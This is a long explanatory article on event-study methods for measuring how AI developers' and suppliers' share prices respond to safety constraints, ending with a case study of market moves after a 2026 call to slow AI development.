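An AI developer's price can move differently from its suppliers' prices on the same morning. At 10:20 a.m. on 2 December, ANT was up 5.7% since the opening, while AMD was up 2.5% on the day and Nvidia was down 1.4%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026).

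SpaceX's share price is an imperfect measure of xAI's value because the company also launches rockets, sells satellite internet and supplies a rival developer. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported contract under which Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power. A constraint that reduced Anthropic's need for computing power could deprive SpaceX of a customer while giving xAI's own models an advantage.

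### Private share sales and listed funds

Private companies set a share price when they raise money. Employees and early investors also sometimes sell shares to outsiders on the secondary market, which provides another price. Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 valued it at $965 billion. By July, secondary sales implied valuations of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and about $908 billion for OpenAI, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026).

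These prices are nearly useless for an event window of a day or two. Dina's brokers described almost no sellers, which can push up the quoted price without any news about the business. If nobody trades during the event window, the last price doesn't change, and a researcher may mistake the lack of trading for a lack of reaction. Sellers may also hold back after bad news, so the only trades are with buyers willing to pay the old price.

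Funding rounds happen too rarely to show how investors react to a safety announcement. Months of negotiation may pass between one agreed price and the next, and the announcement is only one of many things that happen in that time. Some published valuations are targets that a company hopes investors will pay, not prices they have agreed to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), for example, reported that OpenAI had reduced its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion.

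Some listed funds hold shares in private developers, which gives investors a daily price to study. But fund managers usually have to estimate what those private shares are worth, and investors may pay far more or less for the fund than that estimate implies. Destiny Tech100, a fund with stakes in SpaceX and OpenAI, listed in New York in March 2024 and within weeks was trading at many times the value of its holdings. A fall in such a fund's share price may only mean that investors have become less willing to pay a premium over the value of its holdings. These funds also hold stakes in several companies, so the dilution formula applies to them too.

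### Bets on a private company's value

Prediction markets can react within minutes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's third-quarter revenue became public in October 2026, before its listing, prediction markets implied that its value had fallen by about 4%. Mowshowitz thought the fall was small because traders already knew that Anthropic had been through a difficult period. The estimate is for earnings news, but traders could respond to a safety commitment in the same way.

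Converting the price of a bet into a company value requires an assumption about how spread out traders' beliefs are. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer is worth more than $1.5 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and bad news lowers the contract's price from 60 cents to 55. If traders' beliefs about the value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $300 billion, the expected value has fallen by about $38 billion, compared with about $77 billion if the standard deviation is $600 billion. Researchers could estimate the spread from a set of contracts with different thresholds, provided that enough people trade each one.

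The wording of the contract matters too. At Anthropic's first closing price, whether a bet on market value with a $1.5 trillion threshold paid out could depend on whether the rules used 18.4 billion shares or 13.1 billion. Contracts that expire on a fixed date also depend on when the company lists. In September 2026, investors learned about Altman's support for a slowdown and OpenAI's postponed listing at nearly the same time. The price of a contract on OpenAI's value at the end of 2026 could have collapsed because of the postponement alone.

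Derivatives on private companies let traders bet on a valuation going up or down without owning shares. These derivatives can trade around the clock, but the platform still needs a reference price to settle the bets. If that price comes from occasional private sales, the derivative has the same weakness as the sales.

### What eleven days of ANT prices allow

Anthropic's own shares avoid dilution and the conflicts of interest among its partners. However, they traded on only eleven days from 19 November to 4 December 2026, and the price was volatile. The shares fell 8.5% on the second day, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026). They touched $73.85 the following week, then gained 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes'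 *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives their highest close by 3 December as $119.68, which is 62% above the low.

Eleven closing prices give ten daily returns, while MacKinlay's example of an estimation window has 120 trading days. Suppose the daily standard deviation is 8% for ANT's abnormal returns, which seems plausible given these swings, and 1% for the index's returns. An estimate of ANT's usual response to a 1% move in the index, based on ten returns, would then be accurate only to within about five percentage points either way. An announcement would have to move the shares by about 16% in a day to stand out clearly from the noise.

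With so few prices, a researcher can still subtract the index's return from ANT's, assuming that the two normally move one for one, or look at the minutes around a surprise announcement. With the same daily standard deviation of 8%, half-hour returns would have a standard deviation of about 2.2%, so a sudden 5% reaction would be noticeable. The second method works only if the researcher knows exactly when the news broke. AiSeek linked the rebound in late November to debate about Anthropic's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development, and a researcher can't separate the effects of the three using daily prices.

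ANT will have 120 daily returns by mid-May 2027. Even then, a researcher might leave out the first few weeks, because the prices of newly listed shares behave unusually. The offering sold only 1.127 billion of about 13.2 billion shares, or 8.5%, to the public. Existing owners usually agree not to sell for some months after an offering, so a few enthusiastic buyers can raise the price a lot. When those restrictions end, the extra supply can lower the price even without bad news.

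The banks that run an offering can also affect early trading. They usually sell more shares than the basic offering contains, then cover the difference by buying shares either from the company at the offer price or on the exchange, where their purchases can support a falling price. Anthropic's banks had bought all 147 million extra shares from the company by 20 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out that this removed a possible source of demand. The German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested that ANT's coming entry into the Nasdaq-100 index could lift the shares further. Funds that track the index will have to buy ANT regardless of its safety policies.

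### Why the offer price can't reveal a governance discount

The $83 offer price cannot show how much more investors would have paid for Anthropic without the trust that can elect a majority of its board. Investors bought a single package that included the trust, the founders' voting control, the models, the computing contracts and the prospect of rapid growth. There was no otherwise identical company with ordinary governance to compare it with. Using another AI company instead would mean attributing every difference between the two businesses to Anthropic's governance.

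The offering also lacked a governance surprise, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had described the arrangements on 26 October, more than three weeks before the shares began trading. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gave the initial price range as $70 to $78. The final price was 12% above the middle of that range, although the trust and the founders kept the same powers. The increase is some evidence of demand for the shares, but it doesn't show how investors valued the governance.

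Comparing the prices of Anthropic's share classes doesn't show what investors would pay to remove the trust. Anthropic sold voting shares to the public and non-voting shares to its business partners, both at $83. This doesn't establish that investors placed no value on a vote, because the non-voting shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*. The partners also had commercial reasons to invest. Since public shareholders can't outvote the founders, the equal prices show at most that investors placed little value on a vote with little power.

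Now that ANT trades every day, an unexpected change to the trust's powers would be better evidence. The business would be nearly the same just before and after the news, so the abnormal return would come much closer to isolating the value of the governance change.

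## Calculating abnormal returns and testing them

Suppose Anthropic's trust unexpectedly lost some of its powers and ANT fell 4% the next day. To interpret that fall, a researcher would use the estimation window to estimate how ANT would have moved without the news and how often it moves by 4% for no particular reason.

### The market model and the test statistic

Researchers usually calculate the expected return with the market model, a straight line that relates the share's return to the benchmark's:

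expected return = a + b × M

Here M is the benchmark's return on the day. The slope b, or beta, is how many percentage points the share typically moves when the benchmark moves by one. The constant a is the share's average return on days when the benchmark is flat. The researcher estimates a and b by least squares, choosing the line that minimises the sum of squared errors over the estimation window.

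If R is the share's actual return on a day in the event window, the abnormal return is

AR = R − (a + b × M)

and the cumulative abnormal return over an event window of n days is

CAR = AR₁ + AR₂ + … + ARₙ.

The test also needs s, the typical size of an abnormal return on an ordinary day. The researcher squares the abnormal returns in the estimation window, adds them up, divides by the number of days minus two and takes the square root. If abnormal returns on different days are independent, the standard error of the CAR is s × √n, and the test statistic is

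t = CAR ÷ (s × √n).

If the news had no effect and abnormal returns follow a bell curve, t falls outside the range from −1.96 to +1.96 about 5% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result outside that range statistically significant.

After the stock exchange closes on a Tuesday, a hypothetical developer worth $500 billion gives an outside safety board the power to block its releases. Over the previous 120 trading days, a was 0.05%, b was 1.4 and s was 2.0%.

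| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Index return (M) | +0.80% | −0.50% |
| Expected return (0.05% + 1.4 × M) | +1.17% | −0.65% |
| Actual return (R) | −3.10% | −1.20% |
| Abnormal return (AR) | −4.27% | −0.55% |

The CAR is −4.82%, or about $24 billion. Its standard error is 2.0% × √2, or 2.83%, so t is −1.70 and the result is not significant. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −10.4% to +0.7%, or from a loss of $52 billion to a gain of $4 billion.

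A researcher who used Wednesday alone would get a t-statistic of −2.1, which is significant. A one-day window could reasonably be justified because the news came out overnight and investors had all of Wednesday to react, but the researcher has to make that case before seeing Thursday's return.

The standard error above ignores the fact that a and b are only estimates. To allow for this on a single day, the researcher multiplies s by the square root of

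1 + 1/L + (M − m)² ÷ (L × v)

where L is the number of days in the estimation window, and m and v are the mean and variance of the benchmark's return over those days. With 120 days, this barely matters. With ten returns, which is all that ANT had by 4 December, the standard error rises by 22% on a day when the index is two standard deviations from its mean. The critical value of 1.96 is also too low with so few returns.

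The method works much better when a researcher can average over many events. MacKinlay studied 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. For the 189 announcements that beat forecasts, the average abnormal return on the announcement day was 0.965%, with a standard error of 0.104% and a t-statistic of 9.3. The standard error for a single announcement would have been about 1.4%, too large to detect a typical reaction.

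### Benchmarks when AI companies are a large part of the index

A broad index is a poor benchmark for a company that makes up much of it. Suppose a developer is 8% of the index, has a beta of 1.5 and falls 5% on its own news, while every other share stays put. The index falls 0.4%, so the market model predicts a 0.6% fall for the developer. The researcher then measures an abnormal return of −4.4% instead of −5%, because the index has absorbed 0.6 points of the effect. If w is the developer's weight in the index,

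measured effect = true effect × (1 − w × b).

If the developer is part of the market index, the researcher can easily remove it by calculating (M − w × R) ÷ (1 − w) for every day, then estimating the market model again. Here M is the index return, w is the developer's weight in the index, and R is the developer's return. A correction is harder when the news affects many companies in the index, or when other AI news arrives on the same day.

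The next table compares four benchmarks in two invented cases. In both, the true effect on the developer's shares is −3%. In the first, a new law lowers every AI company's shares by 3%. In the second, only the developer makes a safety pledge, and unrelated good news about chips raises all AI shares by 2% on the same day, so the developer's shares fall by 1%. AI companies make up 40% of the ordinary index by value but only 50 of its 500 members. The developer makes up 8% of the index by value, and its shares normally move one for one with each benchmark.

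| Benchmark | Measured effect of the law | Measured effect of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary index, weighted by company value | −1.8% | −1.6% |
| Equal-weighted index | −2.7% | −1.2% |
| Index without AI companies | −3.0% | −1.0% |
| Portfolio of other AI companies | 0.0% | −3.0% |

No benchmark is right for both events. The portfolio of other AI companies removes the good news about chips, as a study of the pledge requires, but it also removes the entire effect of the law. The index without AI companies leaves both in the abnormal return. An equal-weighted index is a compromise. One company's news hardly affects it, because a giant developer has the same weight as the smallest member, but it may track a large technology share less closely, which raises s.

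Researchers can also include both a broad index and an AI benchmark in the regression. This estimates the developer's sensitivity to each, but it still hides the effect of a law that affects all AI companies. Leaving out the AI benchmark makes the abnormal return wrong by the developer's sensitivity to AI news multiplied by the part of that day's AI movement that the broad index does not explain. If the sensitivity is 0.8 and AI shares rise 3 percentage points more than the broad index would predict, the abnormal return will be 2.4 percentage points too high.

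There is good evidence that AI exposure affects returns in ways a broad index misses. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) built an AI factor from the use of more than 400 language models through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different companies' models. The factor combines weekly growth in the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), the money spent and the number of users. Every week, the paper estimated how each American share had moved with the factor over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market's return. The fifth of companies with the highest exposure then beat the fifth with the lowest by 0.60% a week.

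The gap was wider around new models from the leading developers. High-exposure shares beat low-exposure shares by 1.7% over the five days around a release, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other known influences on returns. Developers often publish safety documents alongside new models, so researchers who use only a broad index as their benchmark could read investors' enthusiasm for the model as approval of the safety measures.

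A technology benchmark does not fully solve this. When Borri and colleagues added the return on semiconductor shares to the regressions that measured exposure, the weekly gap fell to 0.35% but remained statistically significant at the 10% level. Their factor is unsuitable as a benchmark for an event window of a day or two, because it is weekly and measures use rather than share prices. It also covers only about 2% of the world's token use and a little over two years. A portfolio of AI shares or funds that trades daily is more practical, if the researcher leaves out the developer and any company that the event directly affects.

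### When the choice of benchmark changes the answer

The choice of benchmark matters little when the windows are short and there are many events at unrelated times. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) confirmed this for companies joining the S&P 500. Joining raises a company's share price by 1% to 4% in a day, depending on the period, while the market's average daily return is about 0.05%. Over hundreds of events, the market's large rises and falls roughly cancel out.

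Errors in the benchmark don't cancel out when there is only one event, and this matters most on volatile days. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury secretary. An earlier study found that shares of financial companies connected to Geithner rose strongly. The market moved by more than 6% on several of the days in that study, so a small error in a company's beta could produce a large false effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu repeated the analysis with a different kind of benchmark, and the effect disappeared.

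An event study can estimate expected returns with a synthetic control, which is a portfolio of unaffected shares. The researcher weights the shares so that the portfolio's returns match those of the affected companies as closely as possible over the estimation window, before the event. The portfolio's return during the event window serves as the expected return. With this method, the researcher does not have to specify in advance which factors influence the companies' returns.

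A good synthetic control for an AI developer may be hard to build. The shares that best match its past returns will probably be those of other AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers, and a major safety law would affect them too. If the researcher excludes them, the remaining shares may be a poor match. A single share is also difficult to match because of its own fluctuations, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu apply the method to groups of companies.

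### Spillovers to rivals

News about one company often changes the value of others. In July 2020, Intel disclosed a delay to its next generation of chips, and its shares fell while those of its rival AMD rose. In June 2021, American regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, and shares jumped both at Biogen and at Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) use these cases in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* to show how an industry index contaminated by such spillovers can make an effect look too big or too small.

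The same can happen with safety constraints. If a developer halts training and its shares fall 3% while its rivals' shares rise 2%, a researcher who uses the rivals as the benchmark will measure a loss of 5%. If investors instead take the halt as a sign that every developer will have to slow down, and the rivals' shares fall 2%, the measured loss will be 1%. Either figure is a reasonable estimate of how the developer did relative to its rivals, but not of how much the halt cost its shareholders.

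AI news can also affect companies that are not obvious rivals of the developer. Johannesson and colleagues cite the fall in the shares of the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer in February 2026, when Anthropic released a tool for legal work. They suggest testing whether the result changes when the researcher excludes affected companies, uses only a broad market index or uses intraday prices. Rivals' returns are worth reporting separately in any case, because they help explain why the developer's shares moved.

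### How large an effect a study can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest average effect that a study can detect with 80% power is about

2.8 × s ÷ √N

where N is the number of independent events, each with a one-day window. The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84. An effect of 1.96 standard errors would be significant only half the time, because random noise would push half the estimates below the threshold. The extra 0.84 raises the success rate to 80%.

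If a company's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a study of that company on a single day can reliably detect an effect only if it is about 5.6% or larger. With sixteen independent events, the study can detect an average effect of about 1.4%.

| Independent events | s = 2% | s = 4% | s = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 11.2% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
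| 64 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

An s of 8% is plausible for ANT in its first weeks of trading, so a study of one announcement would reliably detect only a reaction of more than a fifth of the company's value. Few safety constraints are likely to cost that much. For a listed proxy, the effect is also proportional to its stake, so a smaller stake means a smaller effect.

A researcher would need about 125 independent events to detect an average effect as small as 0.5% with an s of 2%. There have not been that many surprising pieces of news about safety constraints on AI developers, and adding minor news to the list will lower the average effect as well as the noise.

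Low power also makes significant results misleading. Suppose the true effect is −1% and s is 2%. A single-day study then has about an 8% chance of a significant result, which requires an estimate of at least 3.9% in either direction. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 3.9 times the size of the true effect, and about one in eleven has the wrong sign. If journals and newspapers mainly report significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated estimates.

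### Many companies on the same day

It is tempting to increase N by adding companies. If a new law affects ten AI companies, the researcher has ten abnormal returns, but they all come from the same day, and whatever else happened to AI shares that day is in all of them. If r is the average correlation between the companies' abnormal returns, the standard error of their average is

s × √[(1 + (N − 1) × r) ÷ N].

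With ten companies, an s of 2% and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 1.2%. If the companies were independent, it would be 0.6%. An average fall of 1.5% has a t of −2.4 if the researcher ignores the correlation and −1.2 if the researcher accounts for it. Ten companies with this correlation provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Adding more companies helps very little, because the standard error can't fall below about 1.1%.

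Much weaker correlations also produce too many false positives. Kolari and Pynnönen, in *Event-Study Methodology*, calculated how often a common test that ignores correlation would detect an effect where none existed. With a correlation of just 0.05, the rate was about 10% for ten companies and over 40% for a hundred, when it should be 5%.

One remedy is to combine the companies into a portfolio and treat it as a single share. On days when the companies rise or fall together, the portfolio moves a lot, so the portfolio's s already reflects the correlation. This method is simple and easy to check, but it wastes information by giving volatile companies as much influence as stable ones. In Kolari and Pynnönen's simulations, it typically had around 30% less power than their alternative.

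Kolari and Pynnönen (2010), in *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns*, published that alternative. The researcher first divides each company's abnormal return by its own standard deviation, so that a 3% move counts for more in a stable share than in a volatile one. An ordinary t comes from the average of these standardised returns and their spread across companies on the event day. The researcher then multiplies it by

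√[(1 − r) ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)].

With ten companies and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 0.43, so a t of 3.0 becomes 1.3.

Measuring the spread on the event day helps when the news makes prices more volatile, as big news often does. In simulations with 50 companies, where the event tripled the variance of returns without changing their average, the portfolio method gave false positives 30% of the time and the corrected test 6%. The corrected test is less reliable for small groups, and a study of AI developers will rarely have more than ten companies. With ten companies and no change in variance, the test's false-positive rate was 9%.

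### Placebo dates

Another remedy is to run the same analysis on dates when nothing relevant happened. If the effect on the event day is no bigger than on many of these placebo dates, the event probably didn't cause it.

*Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly a study can go wrong without this check. It examines three days in 2019, when the United States and China reached a tentative trade deal, when British MPs voted against leaving the European Union without a deal, and when there was a lunar eclipse. For each day, it tests whether companies that invest heavily had different returns from companies that invest little. The usual test found a significant difference on all three days, but it also found one on 49% of all trading days that year, because some news nearly always affects one kind of company more than another.

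Many studies of AI regulation will face the same problem, because they test whether share prices fell most at the companies most exposed to a law. Companies that are highly exposed to AI rules are probably also highly exposed to interest rates, chip exports and rivals' new models. A common fix is to calculate standard errors that allow for correlation within each industry. Cohn and colleagues found this inadequate, because false-positive rates were still as high as 34% in a test that should have had a rate of 1%.

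They recommend repeating the comparison on 199 periods before the event and checking whether the event's result is extreme among them. By this test, none of the three days in 2019 was significant even at the 10% level. They also developed a version that gives less weight to companies whose shares move together, which detected artificial effects nearly twice as often. Placebo dates don't remove confounding news from the event day. If an interest-rate announcement caused an extreme result, the test will correctly identify the day as unusual, but the researcher will attribute the result to the wrong news.

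### One company and one event

In American securities fraud cases, a study of one company's shares can help decide whether investors may sue as a group. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick (2018) warn in *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* that courts and litigants widely misunderstand the method. Research on AI developers often has to rely on the same kind of study, because events such as the OpenAI board crisis have happened only once.

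The standard test assumes that abnormal returns follow a bell curve, but share prices have more quiet days and more extreme ones than a bell curve predicts. Averaging across many companies makes this less important, but a study of one company can't rely on that. Gelbach, Helland and Klick (2013), in *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies*, found that the standard test performed poorly on American share prices from 2000 to 2007, both raising false alarms and missing real effects.

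Gelbach, Helland and Klick's alternative, the SQ test, compares a share's abnormal return on the event day with its abnormal returns on earlier days. Wright (2009), in *Gelbach, Helland and Klick on Single Firm, Single Event Studies*, quotes their example of testing whether news lowered a share price. The researcher estimates the market model using the event day and 99 earlier days, then ranks the abnormal returns on the earlier days. If the event day's abnormal return is at or below the fifth lowest, the fall is significant at the 5% level. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of abnormal returns.

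Suppose a developer has an s of 2%, much of it due to extreme returns on a few days, and its fifth-lowest abnormal return was −2.8%. A fall of 3.0% is significant by the SQ test, but the standard one-sided test would require 3.3%. At a stricter significance level, such as 1%, the standard test is more likely to make the opposite error and treat a fall as significant when it isn't, because a bell curve understates how often very large falls happen.

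A safety constraint could raise or lower a developer's value, so a two-sided test is usually more appropriate. With 199 earlier days, the result is significant if the event day's abnormal return is at or below the fifth lowest of the earlier returns, or at or above the fifth highest. The test still assumes that the event day would otherwise have been like the earlier ones. That assumption fails if the event falls during a market panic or on a day when the company also reports earnings.

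A valid test does not reduce the noise in a single company's return. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu call this noise "insurmountable" when there is only one company, and they regard single-company results as case studies.

### Minutes, days and months

Shortening the window is often the best way to reduce noise. For an average effect of 1% across 50 companies, MacKinlay puts the test's power at 94% with daily returns, 35% with weekly returns and 12% with monthly returns.

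Measuring returns over less than a day can let a study detect much smaller effects. The New York exchanges are open for six and a half hours, or 13 half-hours. If a share's daily s is 2% and the noise is spread evenly over those hours, its half-hourly s is about 0.55%, and the smallest effect that a study of one event can reliably detect falls from 5.6% to about 1.6%. In practice, trading is busier near the opening and the close, so the researcher should compare the event with the same half-hour on other days. The benchmark's return must cover exactly the same minutes as the share's.

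Short windows also suit only news that investors can understand quickly. The Intel and Biogen news was simple, and the shares of both companies and their rivals moved almost at once. Investors may take days to understand a 200-page safety law, so a half-hour window might capture their reaction to a headline rather than to the law.

Longer windows can catch a slow reaction, but they are much noisier. With a daily s of 2%, the standard error is 4.5% over five days and 9.2% over a month. It is just as hard to show that a share price overreacted and then recovered. If a developer falls 4% on the day of an announcement and regains 2% over the next four days, the recovery has a t of 0.5. Ordinary fluctuations would produce a recovery at least that big about 31% of the time, so it is weak evidence that investors changed their minds.

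Errors in the benchmark also become a problem over months. If a researcher's estimate of beta is too low by 0.1 and the market earns 6% a year more than safe assets, the error adds up to about 1.8 percentage points over three years. Compounding causes another error. If a share and an index have the same average return but annual volatilities of 40% and 16%, the share's compounded growth will typically lag by about 6.7 points a year, because a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to recover. A developer's shares could fall behind the market in the year after a safety pledge because of this effect alone.

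### Many tests and insignificant results

A researcher who tries enough windows will find a significant one. Suppose a study runs 20 tests by combining five windows with four benchmarks. If the event had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here raises the critical value of t from 1.96 to about 3.0.

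That correction is too strict when the tests overlap, as they do with a one-day window and a two-day window. Placebo dates allow a better correction. The researcher runs all 20 tests on each placebo date and records the largest absolute t-statistic. The largest absolute t-statistic for the real event is significant if it exceeds 95% of the placebo values. This accounts for running many tests, provided that the researcher discloses all of them.

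A statistically insignificant abnormal return is not evidence that investors didn't care about a constraint. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion accepts a new constraint, and its abnormal return is −0.5% with a standard error of 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.4% to +3.4%, so the data are compatible with anything from a $22 billion loss to a $17 billion gain.

To show that an effect is small, the researcher has to decide in advance what range counts as small and then check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. If small means less than 1% in either direction, 16 independent events with an s of 2% would be enough only if the estimate were almost exactly zero. Most studies of AI safety news can rule out a catastrophic loss for shareholders but not a moderate one.

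### A checklist for judging a published study

- Did the researchers choose the events, windows and benchmark before looking at returns? If they don't say so, look for results under other reasonable choices.
- When did investors first hear the news, and how likely did they already think it was? The abnormal return covers only the part they had not anticipated.
- Whose shares did the study use? A small stake in a developer produces a small and noisy reaction.
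- Did the event affect companies in the benchmark? For a single large company, multiply its weight by its beta to see what share of the effect is missing.
- What other AI news came out in the window? A rival's new model or a chipmaker's earnings can move a developer's shares more than most safety news.
- How many separate dates are there? A hundred companies on one day may be worth only three or four independent observations.
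- What is 2.8 times the standard error? If the answer is larger than any plausible effect, the study had little chance of detecting one, and a significant result is probably exaggerated.
- How often does the same analysis produce a result this large on ordinary days?
- Does the study give a confidence interval? Convert it to dollars and ask whether both ends would lead to the same conclusion.
- Does the conclusion concern shareholders? A fall in the share price does not show that a constraint is bad for the public, and a rise does not show that it makes AI safer.

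## Market reactions to calls for a slowdown and to training pauses

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to raise their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He proposed outside evaluators, shared safety standards and international rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed. On Monday, shares in the companies that supply these companies' chips fell sharply.

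This episode is easier to study than most because the date is clear. The essay appeared while the exchanges were closed, so Monday was the first chance to trade on it. Xinhua described the calls as unexpected.

It was less clear what the three men wanted to slow down. *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, distinguished three possibilities: releasing models less often, no longer making training runs larger, and cutting spending on data centres. The first would hardly affect chip orders, while the third would hurt the whole supply chain. According to 罗's *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”* (2026), Altman said that slowing down did not mean stopping.

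Nvidia's shares fell 3.36% on Monday 14 September, erasing about $177 billion in market value, according to 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). 第一财经 also reported closing moves for the largest technology companies in *美股收跌* (2026) and for SoftBank in *芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒* (2026).

| Company or index | Main role in AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | −3.36% |
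| AMD | Chips | −4.40% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −4.77% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.25% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −7.25% |
| Alphabet | Developer and hyperscaler | +3.08% |
| Meta | Developer with large data centres | +2.73% |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler, part-owner of OpenAI | +2.03% |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler, part-owner of Anthropic | −1.25% |
| SoftBank (Tokyo) | Part-owner of OpenAI | −11% |
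| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 30 chip companies | −5.86% |
| S&P 500 | Broad American market | −0.48% |

### Nvidia's abnormal return

Suppose Nvidia normally moves 2% for every 1% move in the S&P 500, and its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day. These are round numbers, not estimates from an estimation window. The index fell 0.48%, so Nvidia's expected return was −0.96%. Its abnormal return was −2.40%, or about $126 billion of lost market value.

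The t-statistic for Nvidia's fall is −1.2, which is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −6.3% to +1.5%, or from a loss of about $330 billion in market value to a gain of about $80 billion. On its own, Nvidia's fall is weak evidence that the call for a slowdown had any effect.

The estimated abnormal return of −2.40% depends on the benchmark, and its t-statistic depends on the assumed standard deviation. Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500, so its fall pulled the benchmark down. If its weight was 8%, the rest of the index fell only 0.23%, and Nvidia's abnormal return against the rest was −2.9%. But a standard deviation of 2% may be too low for Nvidia shares, which had risen 8.74% on 27 August after the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year. With a standard deviation of 3%, the original estimate has a t-statistic of −0.8.

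### Comparing chipmakers with their customers

Comparing companies that sell AI chips with companies that buy them is more informative. The five chip companies in the table fell by 5.0% on average, while Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, four of the biggest spenders on data centres, rose by an average of 1.6%, a gap of about 6.7 percentage points.

This comparison removes much of the effect of market-wide news, which affected both groups, but the groups don't respond equally to the market. If the chip companies move 2% for every 1% move in the index and their customers move 1.2%, Monday's fall in the index accounts for about 0.4 points of the gap, leaving 6.3 points. The t-statistic is −2.5, which is significant, if the gap normally has a standard deviation of 2.5 points a day, but only −1.8, which is not significant, if the standard deviation is 3.5 points. A proper study would estimate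 the standard deviation from earlier trading.

Choosing the groups after seeing the returns could exaggerate the effect, but there was a reason to choose these groups in advance, since a cut in spending on computing should hurt chipmakers most.

Most of the gap between Nvidia and its customers opened in the first three minutes of trading, so news that broke later in the day can't explain that part. Nvidia was down 3.57% at 9:33 a.m., according to 钛媒体's *美股“科技七巨头”盘初涨跌不一，英伟达跌超3%*, while the four customers were up 0.2% on average. The gap was 3.7 points then and 5.0 at the close.

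However, news later on Monday could explain much of the customers' gains. Before the exchange opened, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were trading about 1% lower, according to 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026). Alphabet was up 1.27% at 9:33 a.m. and 3.08% at the close. Investors may have taken some hours to decide that a slowdown would be good for Alphabet, or they may have been reacting to something else.

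### Oil, interest rates and Trump

A lot of other news could also have moved prices. Saudi Arabia had shut an important oil pipeline, and Brent crude rose 1% to settle at $105.68 a barrel. Xinhua reported that the yield on 30-year American government bonds had reached 5.38%, and that traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, noted that the 10-year yield had touched 5%.

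Higher interest rates should lower the value of most shares, especially those of companies whose profits lie far in the future. They may explain part of Nvidia's fall but don't easily explain why Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose. That day, oil prices eased after Trump said that Russia and Ukraine wanted to stop attacking each other's energy facilities, and this helped American shares recover some of their losses, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026).

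Political news on Monday was mixed. Trump attacked Amodei's proposal, said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". His remarks should have made a slowdown look less likely and supported chip shares. But 罗 reported that Mike Johnson, the House speaker, favoured guardrails for the industry, and 第一财经 reported that senators were discussing a law to make AI companies prove they had taken reasonable precautions.

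Microsoft published a provisional code of conduct for its AI models the same day. The code bars the models from helping to make weapons, forming their own goals or tampering with records of their reasoning, and Microsoft plans to use it in model development from 2027. Microsoft's shares rose 2.03% that day, but Alphabet's and Meta's rose more. The general rise in large technology companies other than chipmakers is therefore a more likely explanation for Microsoft's gain than investors rewarding a voluntary safety commitment.

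### The week before the essay

Some of the reaction may have come before the essay. The week before, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was resigning because he feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, responded that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, according to 凤凰网科技's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

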